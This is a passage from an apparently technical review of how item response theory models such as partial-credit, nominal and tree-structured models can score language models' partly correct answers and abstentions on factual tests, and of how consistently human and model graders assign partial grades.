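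Both results suggest that the number of categories matters less than the distance between them. A partial grade is useful if many models can earn it but can't earn full marks. Separate grades for "one digit short" and "two digits short" would probably add little.

### When half credit is correct

Under Masters's model, half credit is exactly right for estimating ability, θ. To estimate θ, a statistician multiplies the probabilities of all the language model's answers and finds the θ that maximizes the product. For an answer with score x, the numerator of the probability is exp(xθ) times a constant that doesn't involve θ, and the denominator doesn't depend on the answer. The answers therefore affect the estimate only through the sum of their scores.

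Statisticians call such a sum a sufficient statistic, because it contains all the information about θ in the answers. Dividing the scores 0, 1 and 2 by two gives 0, ½ and 1. A model with 40 correct, 20 partly correct and 40 incorrect answers therefore gets the same ability estimate as a model with 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to the same questions.

The thresholds don't affect this. A partly correct answer earns half credit whether it was easy or hard to achieve. In the Rasch model, a question's difficulty likewise doesn't change the credit for a correct answer. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH!*, argue for applying IRT to language models with an example of one easy and two hard questions. They write that a language model that gets both hard questions right shows more proficiency than one that gets the easy question and a hard one right. That would be true if each had answered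 only the two questions it got right. But if both answered all three, the Rasch model gives them the same ability, because missing an easy question counts against a language model as much as solving a hard one counts in its favour.

Half credit does depend on two other conditions. All items must discriminate equally well, and the partly correct category must lie exactly halfway between wrong and fully correct. If only the first condition fails, Muraki's model applies, and the sufficient statistic is a sum that weights each item by its discrimination. A partly correct answer still earns half its item's weight.

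The second condition is harder to check because both partial-credit models assume it. Muraki notes that they fix the scores in advance as consecutive whole numbers. Fitting such a model can't show that a partly correct answer deserves 0.3, because the formula already sets its score at 0.5.

If Samejima's model holds, the right credit for a partly correct answer instead depends on ability, so no fixed weight suits every language model. In the example with b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1, a partly correct answer is worth half credit at θ = 0, but about 0.78 at θ = −2 and 0.22 at θ = 2. Reaching the partial grade is most of the achievement for a weak language model, while for a strong one it is mainly a sign of having missed full marks.

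Bock's nominal response model, published in 1972, lets the data decide. It makes no assumption about the order of the categories and gives each one its own slope, aₖ, and constant, cₖ:

P(X = k) ∝ exp(aₖθ + cₖ)

The slopes show where the partly correct category lies. The partial credit that best reflects ability is

w = (a₁ − a₀) / (a₂ − a₀)

If the estimated slopes are 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 2 for correct answers, then w = 0.25. Muraki's model is the special case in which the slopes are equally spaced and w is always 0.5. The strict rule loses no information about ability when w is 0, because partly correct answers are then no more evidence of ability than incorrect ones, and the lenient rule loses none when w is 1.

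The net score gives a partly correct answer zero, which is halfway between its marks for incorrect and correct answers and so matches the partial-credit model. CRAG gives more credit. An acceptable answer earns half a point and an incorrect one loses a whole point, so an acceptable answer lies three-quarters of the way from incorrect to perfect.

CRAG's designers chose their weights with users' trust in mind, so an estimate of *w* from Bock's model wouldn't prove those weights wrong. The best *w* for measuring how much a model knows may differ from the best *w* for measuring how useful its answers are. The answer "the 1960s" may come only from models that know a good deal about the subject and still be useless to someone who needs the year.

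### The dispute over disordered thresholds

For real items, the estimated δ₁ is often higher than δ₂. If we swap the thresholds in the worked example, a model at θ = 0 gives 42% incorrect, 16% partly correct and 42% correct answers. Partly correct is then not the most likely category at any level of ability.

Two of Muraki's NAEP items showed this pattern. In one, 45% of students received the lowest score, 10% the middle one and 46% the highest. In the other, the shares were 64%, 1% and 35%. In both, the middle score was never the most likely one at any level of ability.

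A threshold marks the point at which a test-taker moves from one category to the next. David Andrich, whose rating-scale model Masters extended, has long argued that disordered thresholds are a sign that the categories aren't working as an ordered scale, and that researchers should find out why and revise the item or its scoring. Some respond by merging the middle category into a neighbour, although Quan and Wang's results show that the same model will then no longer fit.

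Andrich's critics reply that disordered thresholds show only that few test-takers get the middle score. Muraki points out that the model still describes ordered responses when the thresholds are out of order. As ability rises, a correct answer becomes more likely relative to a partly correct one, and a partly correct answer becomes more likely relative to an incorrect one.

The critics are also right that a threshold isn't the difficulty of a step. In *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, Verhelst and Verstralen argue against reading the model as a description of someone solving a problem in stages. They show that it suits items whose score is the number of parts answered correctly, even when the parts are related. For example, "Who walked on the Moon during Apollo 11?" has two parts, Armstrong and Aldrin. If each part follows a Rasch curve and the two answers are independent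 at any given ability level, the thresholds are in the right order and at least 1.39 units apart. But a language model that has learned one name from a text about the mission has probably learned the other too, so few models will give just one name, and the thresholds move closer together or cross. The thresholds cross because the two facts tend to occur together, even though the grading is sound.

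This dispute matters for factual tests because most of them would probably fail Andrich's check. When the thresholds are in order, a model that is equally likely to be fully right or fully wrong must give partly correct answers at least a third of the time. In CRAG, far fewer than a third of the answers were in the middle category.

For such tests, the slopes in Bock's model are a better check than the order of the thresholds. Muraki shows that the categories are ordered if the slopes increase from one to the next, meaning that stronger test-takers are more likely to be in the higher of any two categories. The partial-credit models assume this order, so they can't test it. If the slope for partly correct answers turned out lower than the slope for incorrect ones, partly correct answers would tend to come from weaker models than incorrect answers do, and giving them extra credit would push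 the ranking in the wrong direction. Andrich's advice to look more closely at the item would apply in that case.

### One ability or several

The model also failed for one item in Samejima's data, mainly because of the middle category. The item was another letter puzzle, and students received the middle score for finding that one letter was 0 and another was an even number. Students could easily see that the first letter had to be 0 or 5, so many probably tried one of them and got lucky. The model predicted that about 5 of the 140 students with the middle score would have solved three or fewer of 12 other items, but 37 did.

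Language models can also get partial credit without the knowledge it is supposed to indicate. A language model that answers "in the twentieth century" to every question about a modern event will often be partly correct. In Bock's model, this would show up on average as a lower slope for the partly correct category, because many weak language models would be in it. But Bock's model couldn't separate these vague answers from those of language models that knew the decade.

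A more basic problem is that the number of partly correct answers depends on a model's style as well as its knowledge. Yona and colleagues got many more coarse but correct answers from PaLM 2-M by changing how the model chose its answer, without changing the model or the facts stored in it. In an IRT model with a single θ, that change can only appear as a change in ability. The same applies to differences in answer length.

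Testers can reduce the problem by using the same prompt and answer format for every language model. They can also fit an item response model with two abilities, one for knowledge and one for precision, but this takes more data. They may also need separate abilities for law, health and engineering if some language models are much better in one field than in another.

### Where abstention belongs

Abstention is the hardest response to place, because it depends on willingness to answer as well as on knowledge. Three imaginary models would each get 50 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. The first answers everything, the second declines 40 of the questions it would have got wrong, and the third declines 60 at random, so it gets 20 right and 20 wrong. The table shows each model's score out of 100.

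| Treatment of abstentions | Answers everything | Declines 40 it would get wrong | Declines 60 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| As incorrect | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| As half credit | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Left out | 50 | 83 | 50 |

None of these treatments gives all three models a score of 50, which would reflect what they know. Counting abstentions as incorrect penalises the model that declines at random. The other two treatments reward the model that recognises gaps in its knowledge, which is a valuable skill but not the same as knowing more facts.

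The net score also places abstentions halfway between incorrect and correct answers. Under the partial-credit model, that would be right only if the probability of abstaining rose and then fell as ability increased, as it does for a middle category. There is little reason to expect this pattern, because a very strong model may abstain on a question that is obscure, and another model may abstain on the same question because it abstains on almost everything.

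Bock's nominal model can treat abstention as a category with its own slope, alongside incorrect, partly correct and correct answers, so the tester doesn't have to decide in advance where it belongs. A high slope would mean that abstentions come mostly from language models that also answer many questions correctly, and a low slope would mean that they come mostly from weak ones. But the slope is an average over all the language models in the data. With only one θ, the nominal model must give two language models of equal ability the same chance of abstaining on a given question, so it can't represent the difference between the first and last columns of the table.

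Tree-structured models handle this better by splitting the response into two decisions. At the first branch, the test-taker either answers or abstains, and this depends on a separate trait, willingness, written η (eta). At the second branch, an answer turns out incorrect, partly correct or correct, and this depends on θ:

P(abstain) = 1 − P(answer | η)

P(score k) = P(answer | η) × P(score k | answer, θ)

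The first factor can be a two-parameter curve, and the last factor can be a partial-credit model. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used a similar two-stage design to separate language models' refusals to discuss politics from the opinions they expressed. They argue that a neutral middle option, such as "maybe", can't replace an option not to answer. By the same reasoning, a partly correct answer and an abstention need to be separate outcomes in the model, even if a leaderboard later gives them the same points.

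A tree model estimates θ only from the questions that a language model chose to answer, so it could still overrate the model in the middle column. It can correct for this selection if most models get the 40 declined questions wrong, because the estimate then reflects that the remaining 60 were easy. The correction fails if the declined questions were hard only for this model, for instance because its training data lacked certain topics. A model that is good at recognising such gaps will look more knowledgeable than it is.

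Testers of language models can check for this by rerunning the same questions with a prompt that forbids abstaining, which is rarely practical with schoolchildren. The forced answers would show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered. They may not be a perfect substitute, since Wachter and colleagues cite research in which models answered a political questionnaire substantively differently when they had to pick an option than when they answered in free text.

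## What has item response theory shown about language models so far?

Researchers have applied IRT to language software since 2016, but they have nearly always reduced each answer to right or wrong first. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), for example, does this for 12 language models on 11 sets of questions. The study closest to factual reliability, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), also uses binary scores. It fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety tests. One of the tests was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. The study used an automatic measure of text similarity to score each TruthfulQA answer as either truthful or not, even when the answer was half true.

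A few studies keep more than right or wrong, but what they keep differs from study to study.

### Mathematics answers with partial credit

In 2024, Fang and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini-Pro-Vision, 88 mathematics questions from TIMSS 2011, an international test for eighth-grade pupils. Ten were open questions that allowed partial credit, 30 were open questions marked right or wrong, and 48 were multiple choice. The researchers marked the answers by hand using the official scoring rules. They analysed the partial-credit questions with Muraki's generalised partial-credit model, the other open questions with the two-parameter model, and the multiple-choice questions with a version of the two-parameter model that allows for lucky guesses.

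Fang and colleagues tested two language models, which is far too few to estimate how hard a question is. They therefore took each question's difficulty and discrimination from the TIMSS database, which holds the answers of about 4,000 pupils from each of 56 countries and regions. This put the models on the same scale as the pupils.

GPT-4 ranked above the average pupil of every country by both the percentage of correct answers and the IRT estimates. Switching to IRT moved Gemini from eighth to seventh and Hungary from 11th to 16th. It also made GPT-4's lead over South Korea less certain, because the IRT estimates had wider margins of error, which now overlapped.

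It's impossible to tell how much partial credit contributed to these changes, because the analysis reweighted all 88 questions at once and only ten of them allowed partial credit. The method also assumes that questions hard for pupils are hard for language models in the same way, which Fang and colleagues themselves call debatable. Designers of factual tests could seldom use the method, because few such tests have the thousands of human answers it requires.

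### Which wrong option a model prefers

An answer can reveal partial knowledge even if it is entirely wrong. In one multiple-choice science question, the correct option is "the Sun". The option "Saturn" tends to attract language models with some knowledge of the subject, but binary scoring treats it like any other wrong option.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted an extended version of Bock's nominal response model to 189 language models and 31,554 multiple-choice questions from 14 tests. They recorded the probability each language model gave to every option, not just its top choice. Their extension accounts for three tendencies that have little to do with knowledge: how strongly a language model concentrates its probability on one option, whether it favours certain positions in the list, and what it defaults to when a question is too hard.

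They then compared the estimated abilities of 48 language models with the models' ratings on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers to open prompts.

| Measure | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.866 |
| Best binary IRT model | 0.885 |
| Bock's model, chosen option only | 0.831 |
| Bock's model, probabilities of all options | 0.766 |
| Extended model of Fei and colleagues | 0.920 |

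Knowing which wrong option a language model chose was not enough to beat accuracy. Bock's original model did worse than accuracy with either kind of data, and the improvement to 0.920 came only from combining the full probabilities with the allowances for habits. Short-answer tests have no list of options, so this result doesn't predict what partial grades would add there. Arena ratings also reflect what people like in an answer, including its style, so matching them more closely doesn't necessarily mean measuring factual knowledge better.

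The study's calculation of information is more relevant. Recording which wrong option was chosen added an average of 101% to the information in a right-or-wrong score, so binary scoring discarded about half of the total. All 14 tests showed a gain. This result depends on the fitted model being accurate, and the gain is probably larger than a single partial grade could provide, because these questions had nearly six options on average.

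Even so, the lost information barely affected the ranking. When Fei and colleagues estimated ability from right-or-wrong scores alone, the ranking of the language models correlated at 0.979 with the ranking from the full data. From the wrong answers alone, the correlation was 0.943. With more than 30,000 questions, half the information is still plenty. The extra detail helps more on a short test, and their model needed only 41 well-chosen questions to reproduce the full ranking fairly closely.

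### Partial confidence and hidden reasons

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, also use scores between 0 and 1, but each score is the probability a language model assigns to the correct option, so a model that assigns it 60% scores 0.6. This measures the model's confidence, not how true its answer is, so it can't stand in for partial credit.

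Their data cover 6,544 entries on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Most entries come from a leaderboard that records probabilities, and 79 have right-or-wrong results from Stanford's HELM project. The method fits the same two-parameter curve to both kinds of score, so language models without published probabilities can be placed on the same scale as the rest. In simulations that started with 100 test-takers scored right or wrong, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong.

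Mixing binary results with probabilities caused a problem in the real data. Twenty-two language models appeared in both sources, and the binary results tended to give them higher abilities than the probabilities did. This is because a model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every question averages 0.6 when the score is that probability, but 1 when the score is whether the option it rates most probable is correct. Combining results from a strict factual test with results from a graded one would pose a similar difficulty, because the same answers would produce different averages.

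Lee and Jo's Microstate Response Model accounts for different reasons for giving the same response. It divides each category into hidden reasons, each with its own slope and constant, and adds up their probabilities. Unlike Bock's model, it can therefore use different slopes for language models that know the decade and those that always answer vaguely, even if both earn the partly correct grade. The tester can still assign the whole category a single credit, *w*.

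The drawback of this flexibility is that the data only partly identify the reasons, and the tester must choose how many to allow for each item. Lee and Jo tried the model on simulated data and on pupils' answers from PISA 2015, an international school test, where it did best overall on fit, simplicity and prediction. They did not apply it to language models. For a factual test, having graders record whether an answer was incomplete, imprecise or partly false may be easier than inferring hidden reasons from the grades.

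### Finding faulty reference answers

IRT can also be used to check the answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger language models were more likely than weaker ones to be marked wrong. They used binary scores from 114 models on 20,986 questions in seven tests.

They first estimated each language model's ability, mostly from questions on which stronger models did better. Then they fitted two curves to every question, one on the assumption that a very strong model would always agree with the reference answer and the other on the assumption that it never would. If the second curve fitted better, they treated the reference answer as suspect. Of the 874 questions flagged this way, 81% had a wrong or subjective reference answer, compared with 3% of the others. When they left out the subjective cases, 95% of the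 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong reference answer.

These figures need some caution because GPT-5.4 labelled references as wrong by combining the judgements of several strong language models. The method and the check on it therefore both depend on the judgements of such models, so a misconception they all share would go undetected.

The method would detect a partly correct reference answer only in some cases. Suppose the reference for "Who walked on the Moon during Apollo 11?" is just "Neil Armstrong". Stronger language models would more often add Buzz Aldrin, and a grader following SimpleQA's rules might treat him as a false extra name. Stronger models would then do worse on the question, and the method would flag it. If the reference for the year of the landing is "the 1960s", most graders would accept "1969", so the method would miss the fault.

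The method would also work poorly if half of the strong language models repeated the reference answer and half gave the better one. Their success rate would level off near 50%, and neither curve would fit much better than the other. Land and Bikel found something similar with questions that had no single defensible answer, which mostly appeared further down their list of suspect questions.

A partial grade could make such faults easier to see. If a reference answer was incomplete, the strongest language models' answers would mostly be graded partly correct, while weaker models' answers would match the reference exactly. In Bock's model, the slope for partly correct answers would then be higher than the slope for correct ones. Test designers could check for this reversal before blaming the language models, though nobody seems to have tried it.

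### No partial-credit study of a factual test

No published study appears to have fitted a partial-credit model to language models' scores on a factuality or hallucination test. The closest studies use response models in other settings. *GIM* (2026) fits one to continuous scores that several graders gave for tasks combining different kinds of thinking. It adjusts for how strict each grader is, and its ranking is close to the ranking by plain averages. *SMART* (2025) applies Muraki's model to short answers scored with partial credit, but it uses language models to simulate students and predict how hard a question is. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies Samejima's model to language models as graders rather than test-takers.

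Researchers often reduce graded scores to pass or fail before they use IRT. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) criticises converting a continuous score to a pass if it exceeds 0.5, because this loses information. According to *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), earlier methods for choosing a small set of questions with IRT all assumed binary results.

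Factual tests can also lose the middle category when researchers leave it out of the analysis. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of factual recall, two language models graded the same 4,160 responses and agreed on 98.2% of them. Most of the disagreements involved the labels "partially" and "other", and the study excludes responses with those labels from its analysis. This makes the results more dependable but removes the answers that a partial-credit model would need.

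Such a model needs a grid with a row for each language model and a column for each question. Each cell should hold one of four grades (correct, partly correct, incorrect or abstained) and preferably the answer itself, so that others can regrade it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that test designers should routinely publish results for each question. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared collection of such results and fits a simple IRT model to three of its datasets, but that model, too, uses only right and wrong grades.

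Artificial Analysis probably already has a suitable grid. If the 86 language models mentioned earlier all answered the current 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions, and 5% of their answers were partly correct, the grid would contain about 12,900 such answers. That is about four per question, too few to estimate two reliable thresholds for each question. By comparison, 187 students earned the middle score on Samejima's letter puzzle.

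Estimating one *w* for the whole test is more realistic, because the estimate can use all 12,900 answers. A rough version doesn't need IRT software. For each question, the tester would group the language models by the grade they received and calculate each group's average accuracy on the other questions. Suppose the averages over all questions were 45% for the incorrect group, 50% for the partly correct group and 65% for the correct group. The partly correct group would be a quarter of the way from the incorrect group to the correct group, which suggests a *w* of about 0.25.

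### Few test-takers and many near-copies

Tests of language models usually have far more questions than test-takers, whereas a school test usually has thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how this affects IRT in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six well-known tests. Traditional ways of fitting IRT models could become unworkable on large tests. Faster methods worked at that size, but they could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or when their abilities were unevenly spread. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) summarizes this work as showing that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item properties well. It follows the simulation study's advice to generate artificial answers from the fitted model and check whether a second fit recovers the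 same values.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a similar check with real answers. They split the language models into two halves and picked the 25 items that discriminated best in one half. On a test of refusing harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half, which means that much of their apparent quality was luck. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figure to 68%. Partial-credit models estimate more values per item and would need at least as much of this adjustment.

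Adding more language models helps less than the numbers suggest, because many are slight modifications of the same original. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 entries in 50 families of 20, and results on a question correlate at 0.5 within a family. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent test-takers that would estimate the question's success rate equally well:

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

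Takayama and Shimizu saw signs that related language models answer alike. On questions about government and politics, models derived from Mistral grouped together, with estimated abilities that differed from those of other models with the same average score. Land and Bikel reduced this similarity in their data by leaving out models whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with those of another model.

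Selecting models by their answers is safer than selecting them by name, because closely related models can behave differently. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mainly reasoning tasks. Two variants of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers in total. But on one task, the first did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C.

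### Several abilities in one test

Luo and colleagues studied how language models with equal total scores can differ. Their response model places language models and questions on a map, where a language model is more likely to correctly answer the questions near it. They also estimated how much each language model gained or lost because of which of its answers happened to be correct. When they removed this effect from the scores of two language models that were only 14 correct answers apart, one rose and the other fell by hundreds of places in the ranking.

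A single ability describes language models' performance much better in some subjects than in others. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, one dimension explained 64% of the variation in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra. In the safety tests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three dimensions to explain 77% of the differences between language models. The dimension they call truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a language model refused harmful requests. That name doesn't quite fit, because the dimension combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether language models refuse such requests.

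A factual test with a partial grade may need yet another dimension, for how precisely each language model tends to answer.

### Which results apply to factual questions

Items on factual tests almost certainly differ in how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the assumption of equal discrimination for all eight tests, including TruthfulQA, and found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within each. A simple total on a factual test, which weights every item equally, therefore probably wastes some information.

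The kind of mistake a language model makes on a factual question is probably also informative about its ability. Fei and colleagues found this in every test they examined, several of which measure factual knowledge. The size of the gain is specific to multiple choice, as are the preferences for A or C, which require lettered options.

The results of Fei and colleagues and of *GIM* suggest that, on a test with thousands of questions, a more detailed response model will leave most of the ranking unchanged. More questions can make up for lost information, but they can't correct a badly chosen *w*. If one language model habitually gives the decade and another the exact year, the wrong credit for "the 1960s" will favour one of them however long the test is.

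## Do graders agree on what is partly correct?

A partial grade is useful only if different graders would give it to the same answers, and unclear instructions make that less likely. The grading instructions Jackson and colleagues published with the first version of AA-Omniscience contain two overlapping rules. One accepts a number that is correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. The other gives a partial grade to an accurate answer with too much or too little detail. The table applies both rules to five of the paper's examples.

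| Answer | Reference | Published grade | Grade by significant figures | Grade by level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100.2 million | 100 million | Correct | Correct | Partial |
| 28.1 million | 28 | Partial | Correct | Partial |
| 25 | 24.8 | Partial | Incorrect | Partial |
| 1.75 | 1.73 m | Correct | Incorrect | Rule doesn't apply |
| 1.5 | 1.5.0 | Incorrect | Rule doesn't apply | Partial |

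Neither rule produces all five published grades. The answers 100.2 and 28.1 both round to their references and have one decimal place too many, but 100.2 is graded correct and 28.1 partial. The difference may be justified, since the question about 28 asks for a figure "in millions of dollars", which might call for a whole number, while the other question leaves the format open. But the instructions don't state this principle, so a grader would have to guess it. The height of 1.75 is included to show that a missing unit isn't penalised, and its wrong last digit looks like an oversight.

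The exact-match rule for identifiers explains the grade of 1.5, but the reason given in the example is that the answer is incomplete, which is close to the definition of a partial answer. A grader that learns from this reason rather than the rule might mark other incomplete answers as incorrect.

Each of these choices changes the net score. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models and found that the net score hardly varied. This suggests that chance has little effect on the score, but a grader that always resolves the conflict between the rules the same way would also give stable scores. Another grading model might resolve it differently.

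### How 98% agreement can hide a problem

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 graded 4,160 responses using the same instructions and agreed on 98.2% of them. The disagreements, about 75 in all, were mostly cases where Gemini chose "partially" or "other" (the grade for responses that don't attempt an answer or that a grader can't verify) and GPT-5 chose a definite grade.

Some of the published examples suggest that neither model was consistently stricter. When the reference was "Swaminarayan Akshardham" and the answer was "Akshardham", Gemini chose partial and GPT-5 chose correct. When the reference was "Kasur District" and the answer was "Kasur", they did the opposite. Both answers left out one word of a name, and in both cases the researchers agreed with the model that chose correct.

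A third question asked how many iPhone 11s Apple had sold. The reference was 159.2 million and the answer was "approximately 160 million". Gemini graded it as correct and GPT-5 as incorrect, and the researchers preferred Gemini's verdict because they considered the rounding permissible. However, their instructions require a match to the last significant figure. The closest example in the instructions grades "around 100k" as "other" when the reference is 120k, which suggests that this answer should also be "other", a grade neither model gave.

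Partial and "other" labels made up less than 5% of all responses in the study. If the sample was similar, each grader used them about 200 times at most, and 75 disagreements would be a lot. An invented example with the same overall agreement shows how this can happen. Two graders each mark 1,000 answers:

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: partial | Grader B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: correct | 495 | 5 | 0 |
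| Grader A: partial | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| Grader A: incorrect | 0 | 4 | 476 |

The graders agree on 982 answers, or 98.2%. But each gives 20 partial grades, and they agree on only 11 of those. Cohen's kappa (κ), a common measure of agreement, corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If we only ask whether each grader chose partial, chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%, because both graders nearly always choose something else. Kappa is then (0.982 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa over all three grades is 0.97, which hides the disagreement over partial answers even though it corrects for chance, so a tester has to calculate kappa for the partial grade separately. The totals hide the disagreement too, since both graders report 50% correct,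 2% partial and 48% incorrect.

Disagreements of this kind may barely change a headline figure but still make a partial-credit model unreliable, because it depends on which answers were graded partly correct. The effect also depends on the language model being tested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* normally leaves out partial grades, but it also reports results with a weight of 0.51 for each, just enough for a fact to pass when every response to a question was partial. With this weight, the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro knew when allowed to reason first rose only from 87.7% to 88.7%. For the small Gemma 3 1B, the share of facts that it could reproduce in their original context rose from 14.3% to 21.6%. The paper calls the results very similar, which is fair for the strongest models but not for the weakest.

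### People disagree in the middle too

Human grades are the usual standard for judging model graders, but people have difficulty with the same answers that model graders do. Two annotators labelled 400 answers for Feng and colleagues after looking up the facts, and their kappa was 0.74 overall. It was 0.85 on 233 answers drawn at random from those where the study's automatic graders roughly agreed, but only 0.50 on the 167 where the automatic graders disagreed. One annotator was also stricter, marking 113 answers as incorrect while the other marked 88. They had no partial label and had to treat an answer with a missing part as incorrect, so these figures don't show how well they would have agreed on a middle grade.

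In 2018 the political scientist Chloe Lim compared the ratings that two professional fact-checkers, PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, had given to the same statements by politicians. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false". Political claims are harder to grade than a person's height or the name of a district, because fact-checkers must also decide what the politician meant. Still, Lim's result suggests that we shouldn't assume experts will agree on what is "partly correct" once they know the facts. CRAG's human graders agreed 94% of the time overall, but their agreement on partly correct answers could be lower.

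### Do scores fall as errors are added?

Another way to test a grader is to add errors to a correct answer one step at a time and see whether the score falls at each step. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?* with 100 questions that people had typed into Google and reference answers of 250 to 700 characters. A language model paraphrased each reference answer, ranked its facts by importance and divided roughly the top 80% into four groups. It then falsified one group after another, producing five versions of each answer, from fully correct to mostly false.

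The team used two kinds of grader on all 500 answers. Six language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters acted as judges, each comparing the whole answer with the reference and scoring it. The other graders split the answer and the reference into claims and compared the claims, much as FActScore compares claims with Wikipedia. One of these graders was the factual-correctness measure from RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit. The others used an openly available language model to split the texts and a small specialised model to compare the claims.

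| Grader | Linear correlation with error level | Rank correlation with error level |
|---|---|---|
| Six whole-answer judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Two claim-based variants | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.94 and −0.96 |

A value of −1 would mean that scores fell perfectly in step with the errors. The claim-based graders came closer to −1 than any of the judges, and the RAGAS score fell steadily from about 1 to about 0.2, roughly the share of facts left intact. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Model size seemed to matter less than the method, because the claim-based variant did about equally well with 12-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

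The test favours graders that count claims, because each level makes more of the claims false. One question asks which country the United States won its independence from. The first altered answer moves the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August, and the next two add similar errors, but all three still refer to British rule. Only the last changes it to Spanish rule. A judge that followed SimpleQA's rule of grading only the direct answer should give the original and the first three altered answers the same grade, and it would score worse in this experiment for doing so. The results are therefore good evidence about grading a whole text, but weaker evidence about grading the answer to a question.

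Gharsallah and colleagues also checked whether the model had introduced the errors as well as a human expert would. Two evaluators compared 80 pairs of altered answers, without knowing which answer in each pair was the model's and which was the expert's. Most comparisons ended in a tie. But the evaluators, who were looking for degrees of error, gave the same verdict on only 41 of the 80 pairs, for a kappa of 0.11.

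### Asking the grader smaller questions

Feng and colleagues tried to make grading more consistent by replacing the single verdict with a form. FactForm, their grader with different weights for different shortfalls, works in three steps:

1. A language model searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short note on the facts, so the answer can't influence the evidence.
2. The model fills in a form. It records whether the answer commits to one candidate, how the answer relates to the reference, whether the note supports it, and whether it contains a false statement about the thing asked. If the note is silent on an answer that differs from the reference, the model relies on its own knowledge.
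3. A program turns the form into a score between 0 and 1. The model's own estimate that the answer is correct makes up 10% of the result.

The test compared FactForm with three ordinary judges that used the same language model but were given only the reference answers. One judge gave 0 or 1, one chose from five levels, and one gave any score from 0 to 1. The test used 998 new answers, and the accuracy figures come from the 384 that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Balanced error is the average of the two columns before it.

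| Grader | Average score of incorrect answers | Average shortfall on correct answers | Balanced error | Average difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Five-point | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| Continuous | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.016 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.014 |

FactForm had the lowest balanced error because it rejected fewer correct answers. Among the ordinary judges, finer scales didn't reduce this error but improved the ranking of answers. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the binary judge ranks the correct answer higher 89% of the time, the five-point judge 93%, and FactForm 98.5%, counting ties as half.

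The evidence explains part of FactForm's advantage. When the ordinary judges also received the note, their balanced error fell to between 0.095 and 0.097, roughly halfway to FactForm's. The rest of the advantage presumably came from the form and how the program scores it.

Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice on up to 427 answers. Across the graders, in-between verdicts such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the least likely to recur on the second run, along with "cannot judge". FactForm therefore gives similar scores to verdicts that a grader might easily confuse.

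Changing the amount of partial credit hardly affected the results. Across 729 alternative sets of weights, the balanced error stayed between 0.073 and 0.081. But only about 1% of the answers received the scores reserved for imprecise or incomplete ones, so changing those scores could have little effect. The human labels were also binary, so a score of 0.6 for a half-right answer counts as an error whichever label the answer has, and the study can't show whether 0.6 is the right score.

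FactForm was less consistent than the five-point judge when a different language model did the grading. Scores from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Terra differed by an average of 0.033 with FactForm and 0.021 with the five-point judge. The two models filled in the form differently for about 5% of the answers, but those differences often turned a pass into a fail. With the five-point judge, their scores differed more often but by smaller amounts.

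### Separating the grader from the answer

Agreement statistics can't explain why two grades differ. The answer may be borderline, or one grader may be stricter or less capable. Item response theory can separate these causes if several graders mark the same answers.

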